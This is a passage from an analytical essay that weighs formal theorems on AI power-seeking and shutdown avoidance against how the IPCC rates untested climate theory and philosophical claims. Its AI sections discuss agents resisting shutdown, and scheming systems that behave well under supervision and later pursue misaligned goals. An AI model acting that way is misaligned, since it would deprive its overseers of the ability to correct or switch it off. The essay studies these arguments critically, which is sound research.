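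Turner and Tadepalli also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player has to find treasure in a temple full of traps. DQN, an early deep-learning program, could not find its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could have directed it to anything outside. With a program that explores better, changing the rewards can send the player after a sword in another room. They infer that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable, and speculate that sufficiently advanced ones will train agents that seek power in the real world.

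The inference about algorithms is plausible but also somewhat reassuring, because developers who can aim an algorithm at almost any outcome can aim it at a good one, if they know how to describe it. They choose just one of the many settings counted in the theorem. Turner and Tadepalli partly accept this, since they list AI aligned with human interests among the cases in which their results are not concerning.

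In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) add training to the model. They consider all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

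Suppose an agent enters a situation unlike anything in training. Its behaviour so far does not depend on how it values states it has never visited, so shuffling the rewards of those states produces other goals that are equally compatible with that behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random, with equal chances. They then prove that at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of these goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, where *n* is the number of suitable states it could reach and keep returning to. The fork has three such rooms, so the share is at least 75%.

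In their model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but receives the reward for a room at every step. If all four rewards are positive and the agent is far-sighted enough, shutdown is not best in any of the 24 relabellings. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the agent keeps receiving the shutdown reward forever, and shutdown is best in six of the 24. Mathematics alone is not enough to choose between the models, because the choice depends on whether the agent's goal would be satisfied by being off for a moment or permanently.

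Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal and that it cares a great deal about the distant future. The strictest is that once the agent is in the new situation, it cannot reach any state from its training. The shutdown state must also be new to it, so the theorem would not apply to agents trained with real shutdowns.

### Random desires and decision trees

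Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* approaches the question through decision theory. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. He represents her desires by a function that assigns a number to every possible way the world could be, and treats the function as a random draw from all such functions. He then asks which choices would be rational for her.

Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. If all Sia wants is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay the milk.

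Gallow sets a low bar for convergence, counting an option as convergent if Sia's chance of choosing it is better than 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of options she has. He finds three biases that meet this standard. Sia is somewhat inclined to leave less to chance, to preserve her desires, and to choose options that give her more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources, for which he would give no better than even odds. Southan, Ward and Semler would dispute the bias towards preserving desires, since they deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

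The bias towards more choices is closest to Turner and colleagues' result, but it can conflict with the bias against chance. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow explained that plans that involve seeking power are more numerous, which favours them somewhat, but they also leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in the decision under discussion.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original idea. He works with decision trees, in which an agent's successive choices, along with chance events, lead to a final outcome. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent has more power in his sense if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

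Tarsney's results hold for any distribution of random goals that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no goal in advance, provided the agent is not indifferent to everything. This makes them more robust than a calculation based on one assumed distribution.

Tarsney proves that if a move would give a random agent all the lotteries it would otherwise have and some more, the agent is more likely to make the move than not. If the move extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to make it. These conditions are demanding, since nearly every real choice closes off some options. He therefore also allows relabelling, as Turner and colleagues do, and gets weaker conclusions. In the basic case, he shows only that the agent is at least as likely to make the move as not.

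Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival. Tarsney supposes that a surviving agent could produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing, so it would lose no options by surviving. He admits that this takes "a modicum of idealization". The assumption fails at the fork, where an agent in the hub can no longer obtain whatever shutdown would have given it. It also fails for an agent that must give something up or take risks to stay alive.

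Tarsney's negative result may be the more useful one. He shows that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of random agents. Suppose an agent facing four possible outcomes must choose between a veto and a boost. With the veto, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. With the boost, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

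An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster should take the veto, which rules the disaster out, while the boost leaves a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should take the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome, compared with 1/3 under the veto. Which option gives more power depends on the agent's goals, so an observer who knows nothing about those goals cannot tell.

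The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing would serve its goals better, whatever they are, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting such power. It may predict little in a world of many rivals, where no agent can hope for such power and seeking it is dangerous. Bostrom similarly limited his warning about acquiring unlimited resources to a single superintelligence without serious opponents.

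Tarsney is explicit that he gives no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be random or anything close to it.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to avoid random goals altogether. People who can override an AI system might revoke its goal at any time, and this possibility reduces how much of the goal the system can expect to achieve. The argument covers a great many goals without assigning them probabilities. But Clark has to assume that the system regards its goal as settled and sees no value in correction, either as evidence about the goal or as a remedy for its own mistakes. A system that is unsure of its goal can have reason to defer to people instead. Clark also concedes that showing the direction of an effect without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". The incentive might be tiny compared with the disadvantages of acting on it.

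### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad accepts the mathematics of Turner and colleagues and attacks what people infer from it.

Thorstad calls one objection premise shifting. The argument for catastrophe needs the claim that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree, but the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks shutdown avoidance belongs later in the argument. It helps explain why people could not switch off a system that was already trying to disempower them, but it is not a reason to expect such an attempt. Power in the theorem's sense is compatible with any goal, including saving the whales. It is also not obvious that disempowering people keeps an agent's options open. Gallow points out that it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

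A defender could say that resistance to shutdown is bad enough. If people cannot stop a system, any fault in its goals becomes hard to repair, whether or not it seeks power over them. This is a fair point about safety, but it changes the conclusion from the system seizing control to the system resisting shutdown.

A more direct reply would argue that when one agent gains power, another loses it. Tarsney shows that this need not happen. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, and who are all so meek that they would accept any other suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, so the argument needs a premise about conflict that none of these theorems contains.

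Thorstad's objection about threat durability replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. With nine Dreamland states and three rooms at the fork, a far-sighted agent would choose Dreamland in 75% of the relabellings, because that is how often it would contain the highest of the twelve rewards. Adding Dreamland would then be an absurdly easy remedy for the danger.

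Few people would rely on this. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that the Dreamland states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it also undermines the original count, since someone would then have to explain why the three rooms should be counted separately when the nine similar states shouldn't.

The best reply is probably that goals are usually about features of the world, not individual states. An agent that wants paperclips will find every part of Dreamland equally useless, while states of the world outside contain very different numbers of paperclips. Turner and Tadepalli take a step in this direction with their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge. One kind of reward function they consider gives points for items such as swords and keys, and they shuffle the points among the items. Extending this to advanced AI would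 require knowing which features such a system would care about.

Thorstad calls his remaining objection motivational inertness. An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would give him a robber's values, but he doesn't think he avoided those values by luck. If blackmailing and murdering her are added to the options, most rearrangements favour some crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

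The analogy is persuasive about people because we have long experience of how upbringing shapes them. We have much less experience of how training shapes AI systems, and Krakovna and Kramar describe conditions under which an AI system's values in new situations really would be arbitrary. Thorstad would presumably reply that good training carries over to new situations, as a good upbringing does. In CoinRun it did not, but the agent there was simple.

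Another answer drops the assumption of an even spread and argues that training favours the dangerous goals. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a system with misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would earn high rewards, and training would reinforce its misaligned goals. If so, the relabellings may understate the danger. This is a better answer to Thorstad because it describes how a system could come to have such values. But it doesn't rely on the theorems, and it assumes that misaligned goals appear early enough for training to strengthen them.

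### Counting arguments and indifference

The premise of this type of argument is that most of the possibilities are of a certain kind, and the conclusion is that an outcome of that kind is likely. Such arguments usually rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should give them all the same probability. The rule works well for dice, because everyone agrees on the list of possibilities and the faces are alike.

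Treating every possibility as equally likely works badly when there are several ways to list the possibilities, because different lists can give different answers to the same question. Suppose we know only that a car took between one and two hours to cover 60 kilometres. If every duration is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half, and so that the car averaged more than 40 kilometres an hour. But the car's average speed was between 30 and 60 kilometres an hour, and if every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance that it was above 40 is two thirds.

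Dreamland has the same problem because it divides one harmless outcome into nine. Krakovna and Kramar use the principle openly when they give all compatible goals an equal chance. Tarsney's conditions are less restrictive because they allow many distributions of goals, but each distribution must treat every listed outcome alike, so the result still depends on how the outcomes are listed.

A similar dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to gain power later. In a 2023 report, Carlsmith examined the argument that a great variety of long-term goals would give a system this motive, while comparatively few goals would make it behave well for the reasons its developers intended. If training selects only for good behaviour, a well-behaved system therefore seems more likely to be a schemer. Carlsmith gave a loose version of this argument some weight.

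Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would show neural networks cannot learn anything useful. For any set of training examples, the functions that fit the examples and fail on everything else vastly outnumber those that also work on new cases. Yet trained networks usually work on new cases, because training strongly favours some functions over others.

Their reply defeats any argument that merely counts goals or functions, but it does not show that scheming is unlikely. A defender of counting arguments can say that we should count the network settings that training is likely to reach, and that schemers might be common among those. That could be true, but it is a claim about how training works, and a list of conceivable goals provides no evidence for it.

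### What the proofs settle

Turner and colleagues refuted the suggestion that a machine would avoid shutdown only if it had human-like instincts. The agent at the fork has no instincts, yet it avoids shutdown in 18 of 24 cases. People who have checked the proof don't need to ask how many experts agree with it.

The calculations are also exact enough to show how much depends on the linking assumptions. The table gives the share of agents at the fork that would choose shutdown, or its harmless substitute, under different assumptions:

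| Assumption | Share |
|---|---|
| Far-sighted agent, all relabellings equally likely | 25% |
| The same, but the agent looks only one step ahead | 50% |
| Far-sighted agent, and shutdown pays a positive reward once instead of for ever | 0% |
| Far-sighted agent, with nine Dreamland states in place of shutdown | 75% |
| Far-sighted agents, 90% of which prefer shutdown after training | 92.5% |

Every row is correct, and no further theorem about the fork would show which one comes closest to a real system. That would require finding out whether trained systems act as if they had a stable goal, how far ahead they plan, what they count as success, and how training distributes their goals. Even a good match would not show whether people lose out when the system gains options.

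Suppose someone is certain of the theorem and thinks there is a 20% chance that training leaves goals as scattered as the relabellings. Multiplying that 20% by the 75% from the mathematics gives a probability of about 15% that a far-sighted system at the fork would avoid shutdown for this reason. The 20% has to come from evidence about training.

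## How has the IPCC rated theory that ran ahead of observation?

The IPCC's guidance has no rule for weighing theory that has not been checked against observation, so author teams have had to decide case by case. They have rated mechanisms that scientists have rarely observed, and even some claims in moral philosophy.

### Water vapour and a colder stratosphere

Warm air can hold more water vapour than cold air, by about 7% per degree Celsius according to the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, a nineteenth-century law of thermodynamics. Water vapour is a greenhouse gas, so the extra vapour should cause further warming, which climate scientists call a positive feedback.

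The law sets only the maximum amount of vapour that air can hold, and desert air holds far less. To predict how much vapour a warmer atmosphere will contain, scientists also have to assume that relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the maximum, will stay roughly constant. The IPCC (2007) stated this condition, writing that the physics predicts a strong feedback "if relative humidity (RH) is close to unchanged". The condition is a linking assumption like those in the AI arguments.

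The IPCC had more trouble with the assumption than with the law. Its second assessment, in the 1990s, implied that the feedback in the lower atmosphere followed directly from Clausius–Clapeyron. The IPCC's *The Scientific Basis* corrected this in 2001, explaining that the law's control is that simple only in the boundary layer, the lowest kilometre or so of air. Higher up, humidity depends heavily on storms, and by then the main worry was how models represent the fine detail of cloud and rain formation in the tropics.

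The physical science volume of the sixth assessment (2021) reports that total atmospheric water vapour "very likely" increased from the 1970s, at a rate consistent with 7% per degree of warming. In the same volume, the IPCC's *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* gives the water vapour feedback high confidence. It estimates the feedback at 1.30 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, including a smaller, opposing effect from changes in how temperature falls with height. The planet's basic tendency to lose more heat as it warms is 3.22 in the same units, and subtracting the feedback leaves 1.92. If these were the only two effects, a given amount of extra heat would warm the planet about two thirds more with the feedback than without it.

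In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a model of a single column of air to calculate that more carbon dioxide would warm the surface but cool the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. Carbon dioxide has this cooling effect because, in the stratosphere, it mainly helps the air radiate heat to space. A brighter Sun would warm both the surface and the stratosphere, so the pattern helps to distinguish greenhouse warming from solar warming. Scientists later observed the cooling, and the IPCC (2021), in its answers to frequently asked questions, lists it among "confirmed predictions" that point to greenhouse gases.

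The confirmation is less clear than that phrase suggests. In the same assessment's *Summary for Policymakers*, Allan, Arias and colleagues judged it extremely likely that human-caused ozone loss was the main driver of cooling in the lower stratosphere between 1979 and the mid-1990s. The theory correctly predicted cooling, but another cause was mainly responsible for it in that layer and period. An observation supports a theory less strongly when a rival cause would also have produced it.

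### Confidence in a direction

A system of Atlantic currents carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Theory suggests that these currents will weaken, because warming and fresh water make the surface of the North Atlantic lighter and less likely to sink. Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues judged in *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* that the currents will very likely weaken this century under every emissions scenario they considered.

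They reached this judgement without a reliable record of a decline. They had low confidence in the reconstructed and modelled changes for the twentieth century, because the trends disagreed, and low confidence in any figure for the future. Yet they had high confidence in the decline as a qualitative feature "based on process understanding". This is the most encouraging of the IPCC ratings discussed here for a defender of the AI arguments, because the assessors were highly confident in the direction of an effect that nobody has measured well, based on their knowledge of how the parts work.

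However, oceanographers can measure how heat and salt change the density of seawater, and their models calculate the result from equations that work in other seas. The IPCC gives much lower ratings when the mechanism is in doubt. Some theorists have proposed that climate feedbacks could shift abruptly across the whole globe over a narrow range of temperature. The IPCC has low confidence "as to whether such behaviour exists at all", because the mechanisms are highly uncertain.

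The same chapter assigns high confidence to the finding that the planet becomes more sensitive to extra heat as it warms. Climate models and reconstructions of ancient climates each support this with only medium confidence, but the two lines of evidence are independent and agree on the sign of the effect. The chapter gives no figure for the size of the effect because the estimates varied so much.

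### Ice cliffs

In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard published projections in which Antarctica lost ice far faster than in other models, because their model included a proposed process called marine ice cliff instability. Floating ice shelves surround much of the Antarctic ice sheet. In a warmer climate, surface meltwater can run into cracks in a shelf and break it up, which exposes a bare cliff at the edge of the ice sheet. If the cliff is tall enough, the ice can't support its own weight and collapses. Where the ground slopes down inland, the next cliff is taller, so the collapse continues.

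Each step is reasonable, but the whole sequence has hardly ever been observed. In a 2019 special report on the oceans and ice, the IPCC found low agreement on the exact mechanism and limited evidence of it in the present or past, and called its validity "unproven". The IPCC left DeConto and Pollard's results out of its projections because the ice shelves in their model began to melt several decades earlier than another study had suggested.

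Two years later Fox-Kemper and colleagues reviewed the evidence again:

- One glacier in Antarctica, Crane Glacier, had retreated in the way the hypothesis implies, after the ice shelf in front of it collapsed. Two glaciers in Greenland had behaved similarly but might not represent Antarctica.
- Steep cliffs in Greenland commonly turn into short floating tongues of ice and do not collapse catastrophically.
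- Theoretical work suggested that cliffs might fail only after a shelf broke up very rapidly, which would take unusually large amounts of meltwater.
- Models could reproduce the sea levels of past warm periods without the process, though data from the last warm period before ours slightly favoured it in the one ice sheet model that included it.

The IPCC gave low confidence to simulations of ice cliff collapse. By then DeConto and colleagues had improved their climate simulation, so the ice shelves in it broke up later. Under very high emissions, their revised model had Antarctica adding 0.34 metres to sea level by 2100, against 0.12 metres in the IPCC's central estimate. By 2300 their median was 9.6 metres, while the projections without ice cliff collapse did not exceed about 3.1 metres.

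The IPCC kept its low-confidence sea level estimates out of its main projections but still showed them to governments. The likely range for global sea level rise by 2100 under very high emissions is 0.63 to 1.01 metres, which includes only processes projected with at least medium confidence. Allan and colleagues added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, "cannot be ruled out". Their chart of future sea level has a dashed curve above the shaded ranges, and the caption explains that the curve is not part of a likely range. Fox-Kemper and colleagues gave a figure of up to 16 metres by 2300, also with low confidence. One headline statement for policymakers describes outcomes such as ice sheet collapse as "part of risk assessment".

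The IPCC had handled a similar problem differently in 2007. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a critical study of the panel, the IPCC left rapid changes in ice flow out of that year's assessment and only noted the omission. A sea wall planned from the middle of the projections would have been much lower than one that allowed for the high end.

The IPCC's newer practice of calling the high-end outcome a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline can mislead, because nobody has a good estimate of its likelihood. *Past and future sea level rise*, a guide from the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, describes the probability of such a storyline as "low or not well known". A reader who sees only the IPCC's label would assume the probability is low. An assessor who borrowed the format for AI catastrophe would do better to say that the probability is unknown.

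Fox-Kemper and colleagues also rated a conditional claim separately from projections of its trigger. In a related process, marine ice sheet instability, the edge of the ice sheet can retreat by itself once it lies on ground that slopes down inland and has lost the support of its shelf. They had medium confidence in simulating this retreat, but low confidence in projecting the melting and break-up of the shelves that would set it off. The conditional claims about AI agents would also suit this treatment.

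Research since then has weakened the ice cliff hypothesis without settling it. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues used three ice sheet models to simulate what would happen if the floating ice around part of West Antarctica collapsed. Thwaites Glacier, which causes the most concern, did not retreat further this century in any of them. When they forced the glacier back to expose a taller cliff, the ice thinned quickly and the cliff stabilised. A summary on the Antarctic Environments Portal, a website for policymakers, still describes the instabilities as poorly understood and a source of "deep uncertainty". Given this evidence, the IPCC's low rating was about right, as was its decision to show the number anyway.

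### Ratings for moral philosophy

The ice cliffs are at least something a satellite could see. For its fifth assessment, the IPCC also had to deal with questions of justice and value, and it recruited philosophers, including John Broome of Oxford, to help write a chapter on them. Kolstad, Urama and colleagues (2014), in *Social, Economic, and Ethical Concepts and Methods*, did attach ratings to philosophical claims, as these examples from their executive summary show:

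| Claim | Rating |
|---|---|
| Moral and political philosophy can help to resolve ethical questions about climate change | Medium confidence |
| Compensatory and distributive justice can provide grounds for duties to pay for some climate damage | Medium confidence |
| It may be advisable to weight costs and benefits by who receives them | Medium confidence |
| The appropriate discount rate is one to three times the growth rate of consumption per person | Medium confidence |
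| Climate change is a "tragedy of the commons" | High confidence |
| Climate change has effects both inside and outside markets | None |

Most of the philosophical claims contain "can" or "may". Someone could accept that a theory of justice can support a duty to pay and still reject the theory, so medium confidence in the claim reveals little about whether the duty exists. In the body of the chapter, the opening discussion of justice and responsibility has no ratings. Kolstad and colleagues wrote there that the literature has "no agreement on a correct answer to the question, what is just?" and that they would indicate where opinions differ. They said they aimed to give policymakers concepts and arguments and leave the ethical questions to them. Jotzo and Stern, who both helped write the fifth assessment, explained in an article that the report did not provide the answers because the IPCC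 does not prescribe policy.

The claim about the discount rate is bolder. Like the rate in the power-seeking theorems, the discount rate makes later amounts count for less, but here a higher rate reduces them more. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, the range in the table runs from 2% to 6%. At 2%, a loss of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $138 today, and at 6%, about $3. Kolstad and colleagues gave this range medium confidence but added that it ultimately depends on normative choices. They used typical values from the literature, so the rating reflects what economists tend to assume at least as much as the strength of an argument.

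The tragedy of the commons is closer to the instrumental convergence thesis, because it also predicts behaviour from incentives. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit, so countries acting in their own interest will cut too little. Kolstad and colleagues gave this high confidence and stated it conditionally, saying that mitigation will fail "if each agent (individual, institution or country) acts independently in its own selfish interest". They also knew the agents, since governments had been negotiating over emissions for more than two decades by then, whereas most of the agents in the AI arguments have not been built.

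In the same summary, Kolstad and colleagues had high confidence that the damage functions in existing economic models, which convert a rise in temperature into a loss of income, were "of low reliability". They gave this rating because the functions were highly simplified and had little empirical support, and mathematical precision did not improve it. The power-seeking theorems have a stronger claim to be correct as mathematics, but applying them to the world raises the same questions about simplification and empirical support.

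The IPCC has therefore rated conceptual claims, and its practice does not rule out rating the AI arguments. But these ratings are a weak precedent, because the IPCC seldom explains in the summary what evidence supports a philosophical claim or how it weighed opposing views.

### How authors use the scale

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) provides survey evidence on how authors choose ratings. In 2018 the researchers wrote to experts contributing to the sixth assessment cycle, and 346 opened the survey. People could skip questions, and nearly half did not give their discipline, so the comparisons between disciplines rest on small groups.

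Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 69% of earth scientists and about half of life scientists, social scientists and engineers. The people who would most likely assess a conceptual argument about agents are therefore among those who use the scale least.

Kause and colleagues also showed the experts seven combinations of evidence and agreement and asked what confidence level they would assign to each. Between 210 and 247 people answered each question. Confidence rose with both ratings, and somewhat more with evidence than with agreement. When both were low, 88% still gave a confidence level, although the guidance tells authors to use only the two summary terms in that case. A survey question that offers five levels may tempt people to pick one, but authors who did the same in a real assessment would report low confidence where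 the guidance calls for no confidence level.

The experts also had trouble keeping confidence separate from probability. Kause and colleagues asked them which range of probabilities best matched phrases such as "likely" with "high confidence". For that phrase, half of the answers fell inside the official range of 66 to 100%. For "likely" with "medium confidence", only 18% did, and the ranges were wider and closer to 50%. The experts were apparently using confidence to adjust the probability, which is a natural way to read the words but not how the IPCC defines them. If the people who write the reports do this, a minister who saw "low confidence" beside a claim about AI catastrophe would probably conclude that the catastrophe was improbable.

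Some of the experts doubted that the scale suited their subject. One asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" Another used only the terms for evidence and agreement, and did not believe that these could be "squashed into a single confidence statement". Rating evidence and agreement separately seems better for a conceptual argument, where the two ratings may have little to do with each other.

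The chapter *Uncertainty* raises a different concern, that the scale determines what gets attention. IPCC authors are supposed to attach calibrated terms to key findings, so work that is hard to rate, such as interpretive social science, tends not to become a key finding. Governments also use the scale as a bargaining tool. When they met in 2021 to approve the physical science summary line by line, the Saudi delegation repeatedly questioned statements that had no number or calibrated term and objected to the word "unequivocally" in the headline about human influence. The delegates eventually accepted a compromise. German delegates, by contrast, asked why some findings were not simply facts. A conceptual argument about AI would be easy to challenge in such a meeting, since its supporters would have few numbers to offer.

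Recent work on applying the guidance has focused on evidence that reviewers can count. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* relies on systematic reviews. It offers intermediate steps for topics that don't have such reviews yet, but these too are meant for quantitative studies of policy.

### Support inherited from tested physics

The climate theories that earned high ratings before full confirmation did not start from nothing. Their central parts had already passed tests elsewhere:

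| Claim | Tested in other settings | Left to establish for the climate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water vapour amplifies warming | How much vapour air can hold, and how vapour absorbs heat | Whether relative humidity stays roughly constant | High confidence |
| The Atlantic circulation will weaken | How heat and salt change the density of seawater | How large the change will be | High confidence in direction, low in size |
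| Ice cliffs will collapse in a runaway | Strength of ice in laboratory experiments | How shelves break up and how tall cliffs fail | Low confidence |

Laboratory measurements of water vapour apply to the atmosphere because the molecules behave the same way in both places, though how winds and storms move the vapour remains uncertain. Tests on ice apply less well to ice cliffs, because a block in a laboratory may not break the way a cliff a hundred metres high does.

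Decision theory and the theory of reinforcement learning arguably give the AI arguments a similar basis in tested theory. Computer scientists have proved that some simple learning programs find the optimal policy if they try every action in every state often enough, and have observed them doing so. Larger programs built on the same ideas became better than any human at Go. Chess programs rewarded only for winning still learn to protect their pieces because pieces help them win, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. Economists can often use decision theory to predict what firms and investors will do by treating them as maximisers, at least where those who make mistakes lose out to competitors.

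Critics can reply that the two theories had most of their successes in conditions unlike those the AI arguments describe. The proofs about learning programs cover small worlds that an agent can explore completely, and they do not extend to large neural networks that learned mostly from human writing. Such a network may not pursue its reward at all, as Turner argued. Expected utility theory by itself does not rule out any particular behaviour, because almost anything an agent does would be best under some set of preferences. It can be used to predict behaviour only with added assumptions about what the agent wants. When psychologists and economists added plausible assumptions and tested the theory on people, they found regular violations, including a famous one that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

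Both sides are partly right. The chess example supports the inference from "useful" to "pursued", but only for an agent that plans well and has one clear goal, in a game where no one objects if it captures everything on the board. It offers no evidence about whether an agent with many goals would take things from people. The AI arguments use a well-understood account of what would help a planner, which is roughly comparable to the Clausius–Clapeyron relation. They also assume that real systems are planners of that kind, which is comparable to assuming constant relative humidity. Theory alone could not establish either assumption.

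How much the theory supports the arguments also depends on what companies build. The support is considerable for a system that searches through possible plans for the one with the highest score, because such a system closely resembles the programs theorists have studied. It is much weaker for a language model that has learned to imitate people and then to please them, even if that model is better at making plans.

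## Can an argument gain support without being tested?

Someone can become more worried about AI after reading about Omohundro's chess robot, without learning any new fact about a machine. The climate theories that earned early trust had passed laboratory tests of their parts, whereas this reader has only followed a piece of reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether that justifies changing one's mind, and by how much.

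### Learning what follows from what you know

Many philosophers who study evidence use Bayesian theory, which represents a person's confidence in a claim as a number between 0 and 1. These numbers must obey the laws of probability. In this theory, evidence confirms a hypothesis if learning the evidence raises the hypothesis's probability.

The laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal Bayesian is certain from the start about what follows from what and can't learn anything from a valid argument. Real people do learn from arguments, and it seems harsh to call them irrational for it. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), thought that not knowing the smallest prime number above a million was no more irrational than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds.

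Garber was trying to solve a puzzle posed by the philosopher Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the irregularity for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1, and evidence with probability 1 cannot raise the probability of a theory. Yet Einstein seems to have had good reason to become more confident in his theory.

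Garber answers that Einstein instead learned that his theory entailed the irregularity. To allow for this kind of learning, Garber proposes that we treat Bayesian theory as a "hand-held calculator" for one problem at a time, rather than as the design for a robot scientist that knows all of logic. The user enters only the sentences that matter to the problem. One of them can be "the theory entails the evidence", which gets a probability between 0 and 1 like any factual claim. Garber adds a rule that anyone certain of the theory and certain that it entails the evidence must also be certain of the evidence. He proves that a person can follow this rule and be unsure about what entails what without being inconsistent.

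In his numerical example, the scientist is already certain of the evidence and divides the remaining possibilities like this:

| | Theory true | Theory false |
|---|---|---|
| Theory entails the evidence | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Theory does not entail it | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The theory starts with a probability of 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4. When the scientist works out that it entails the evidence, only the top row is left, and the probability rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If the scientist had found that it doesn't entail the evidence, only the bottom row would have been left, and the probability would have fallen to about 0.17. Likewise, a reader who becomes more worried after learning that most goals give a planner a reason to avoid being switched off should have become less worried if the reasoning had failed.

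Garber proves only that learning an entailment can raise a theory's probability. Whether it does depends on the starting probabilities, and it may even lower the theory's probability. Someone who is almost certain that a conclusion is false should doubt a premise more after learning that it entails that conclusion. Two people can therefore study the same valid argument for AI catastrophe and reasonably respond differently, one becoming more confident in the conclusion and the other less confident in a premise. Someone who built a hypothesis to fit the evidence gains no support for it from the connection between them, because they already knew about it. Similarly, a reader who has already absorbed an argument should not change their view on hearing it again.

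Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches like Garber's cannot solve the puzzle about old evidence and that an ordinary Bayesian solution exists. Others have tried to extend Garber's idea from strict entailment to looser explanatory links, which would suit the AI arguments better because few of them are strict deductions. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these extensions are either unsound or poorly motivated. These critics dispute how to model learning from an argument, but few people would deny that such learning happens.

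### A theory without rivals

The philosopher Richard Dawid goes further, arguing that observations about how research has gone can support a theory nobody has tested. His main example is string theory, which proposes that tiny strings underlie all of physics and would explain gravity and the other forces together. No foreseeable particle collider could detect the strings, yet many physicists have trusted the theory for decades.

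Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, describes three arguments that he thinks can justify some of this trust:

- **No alternatives.** Scientists have searched hard and long for another theory that solves the same problem and have found none.
- **Track record**, which Dawid calls the meta-inductive argument. Similar theories in the same field have tended to succeed once somebody tested them.
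- **Unexpected explanation.** A theory designed to solve one problem turns out to solve others as well.

The term "non-empirical confirmation" is slightly misleading, because all three arguments start from observations about research, though the theory itself does not predict these observations. Each observation would be more likely if only a few theories could fit the known facts, and in that case the theory scientists have found is more likely to be right.

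*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) turned the first argument into a theorem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a theory is equally likely to have few or many possible rivals. Its chance of being right is 80% if it has few and 10% if it has many, so 45% overall. Suppose also that a long search would find no rival 90% of the time if there are few, and 30% of the time if there are many. If the search finds none, the chance that there are few rivals rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance that the theory is right rises from 45% to 62.5%.

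The theorem covers any probabilities that meet five conditions, most of them mild. More rivals must never make the theory more likely to be right. They must also never make a failed search more likely, and a harder problem must never make rivals easier to find. The difficulty of the problem must not depend on how many rivals exist. The search must be evidence about the theory only through what it shows about the number of rivals. Finally, the reasoner must take at least two numbers of rivals seriously, and think that the smaller one makes both a failed search and a correct theory more likely. The theorem holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many rivals, provided they are not certain of it.

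The increase may be very small, because a search can also fail when the problem is too hard for the people working on it. Dawid and colleagues point out this possibility themselves. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem is too hard for anyone to find a rival, however many exist. With the other numbers unchanged, the theory's probability rises only from 45% to about 52%, while the probability that the problem is too hard rises from 50% to 62.5%. The failed search is then stronger evidence that the problem is too hard than it is for the theory.

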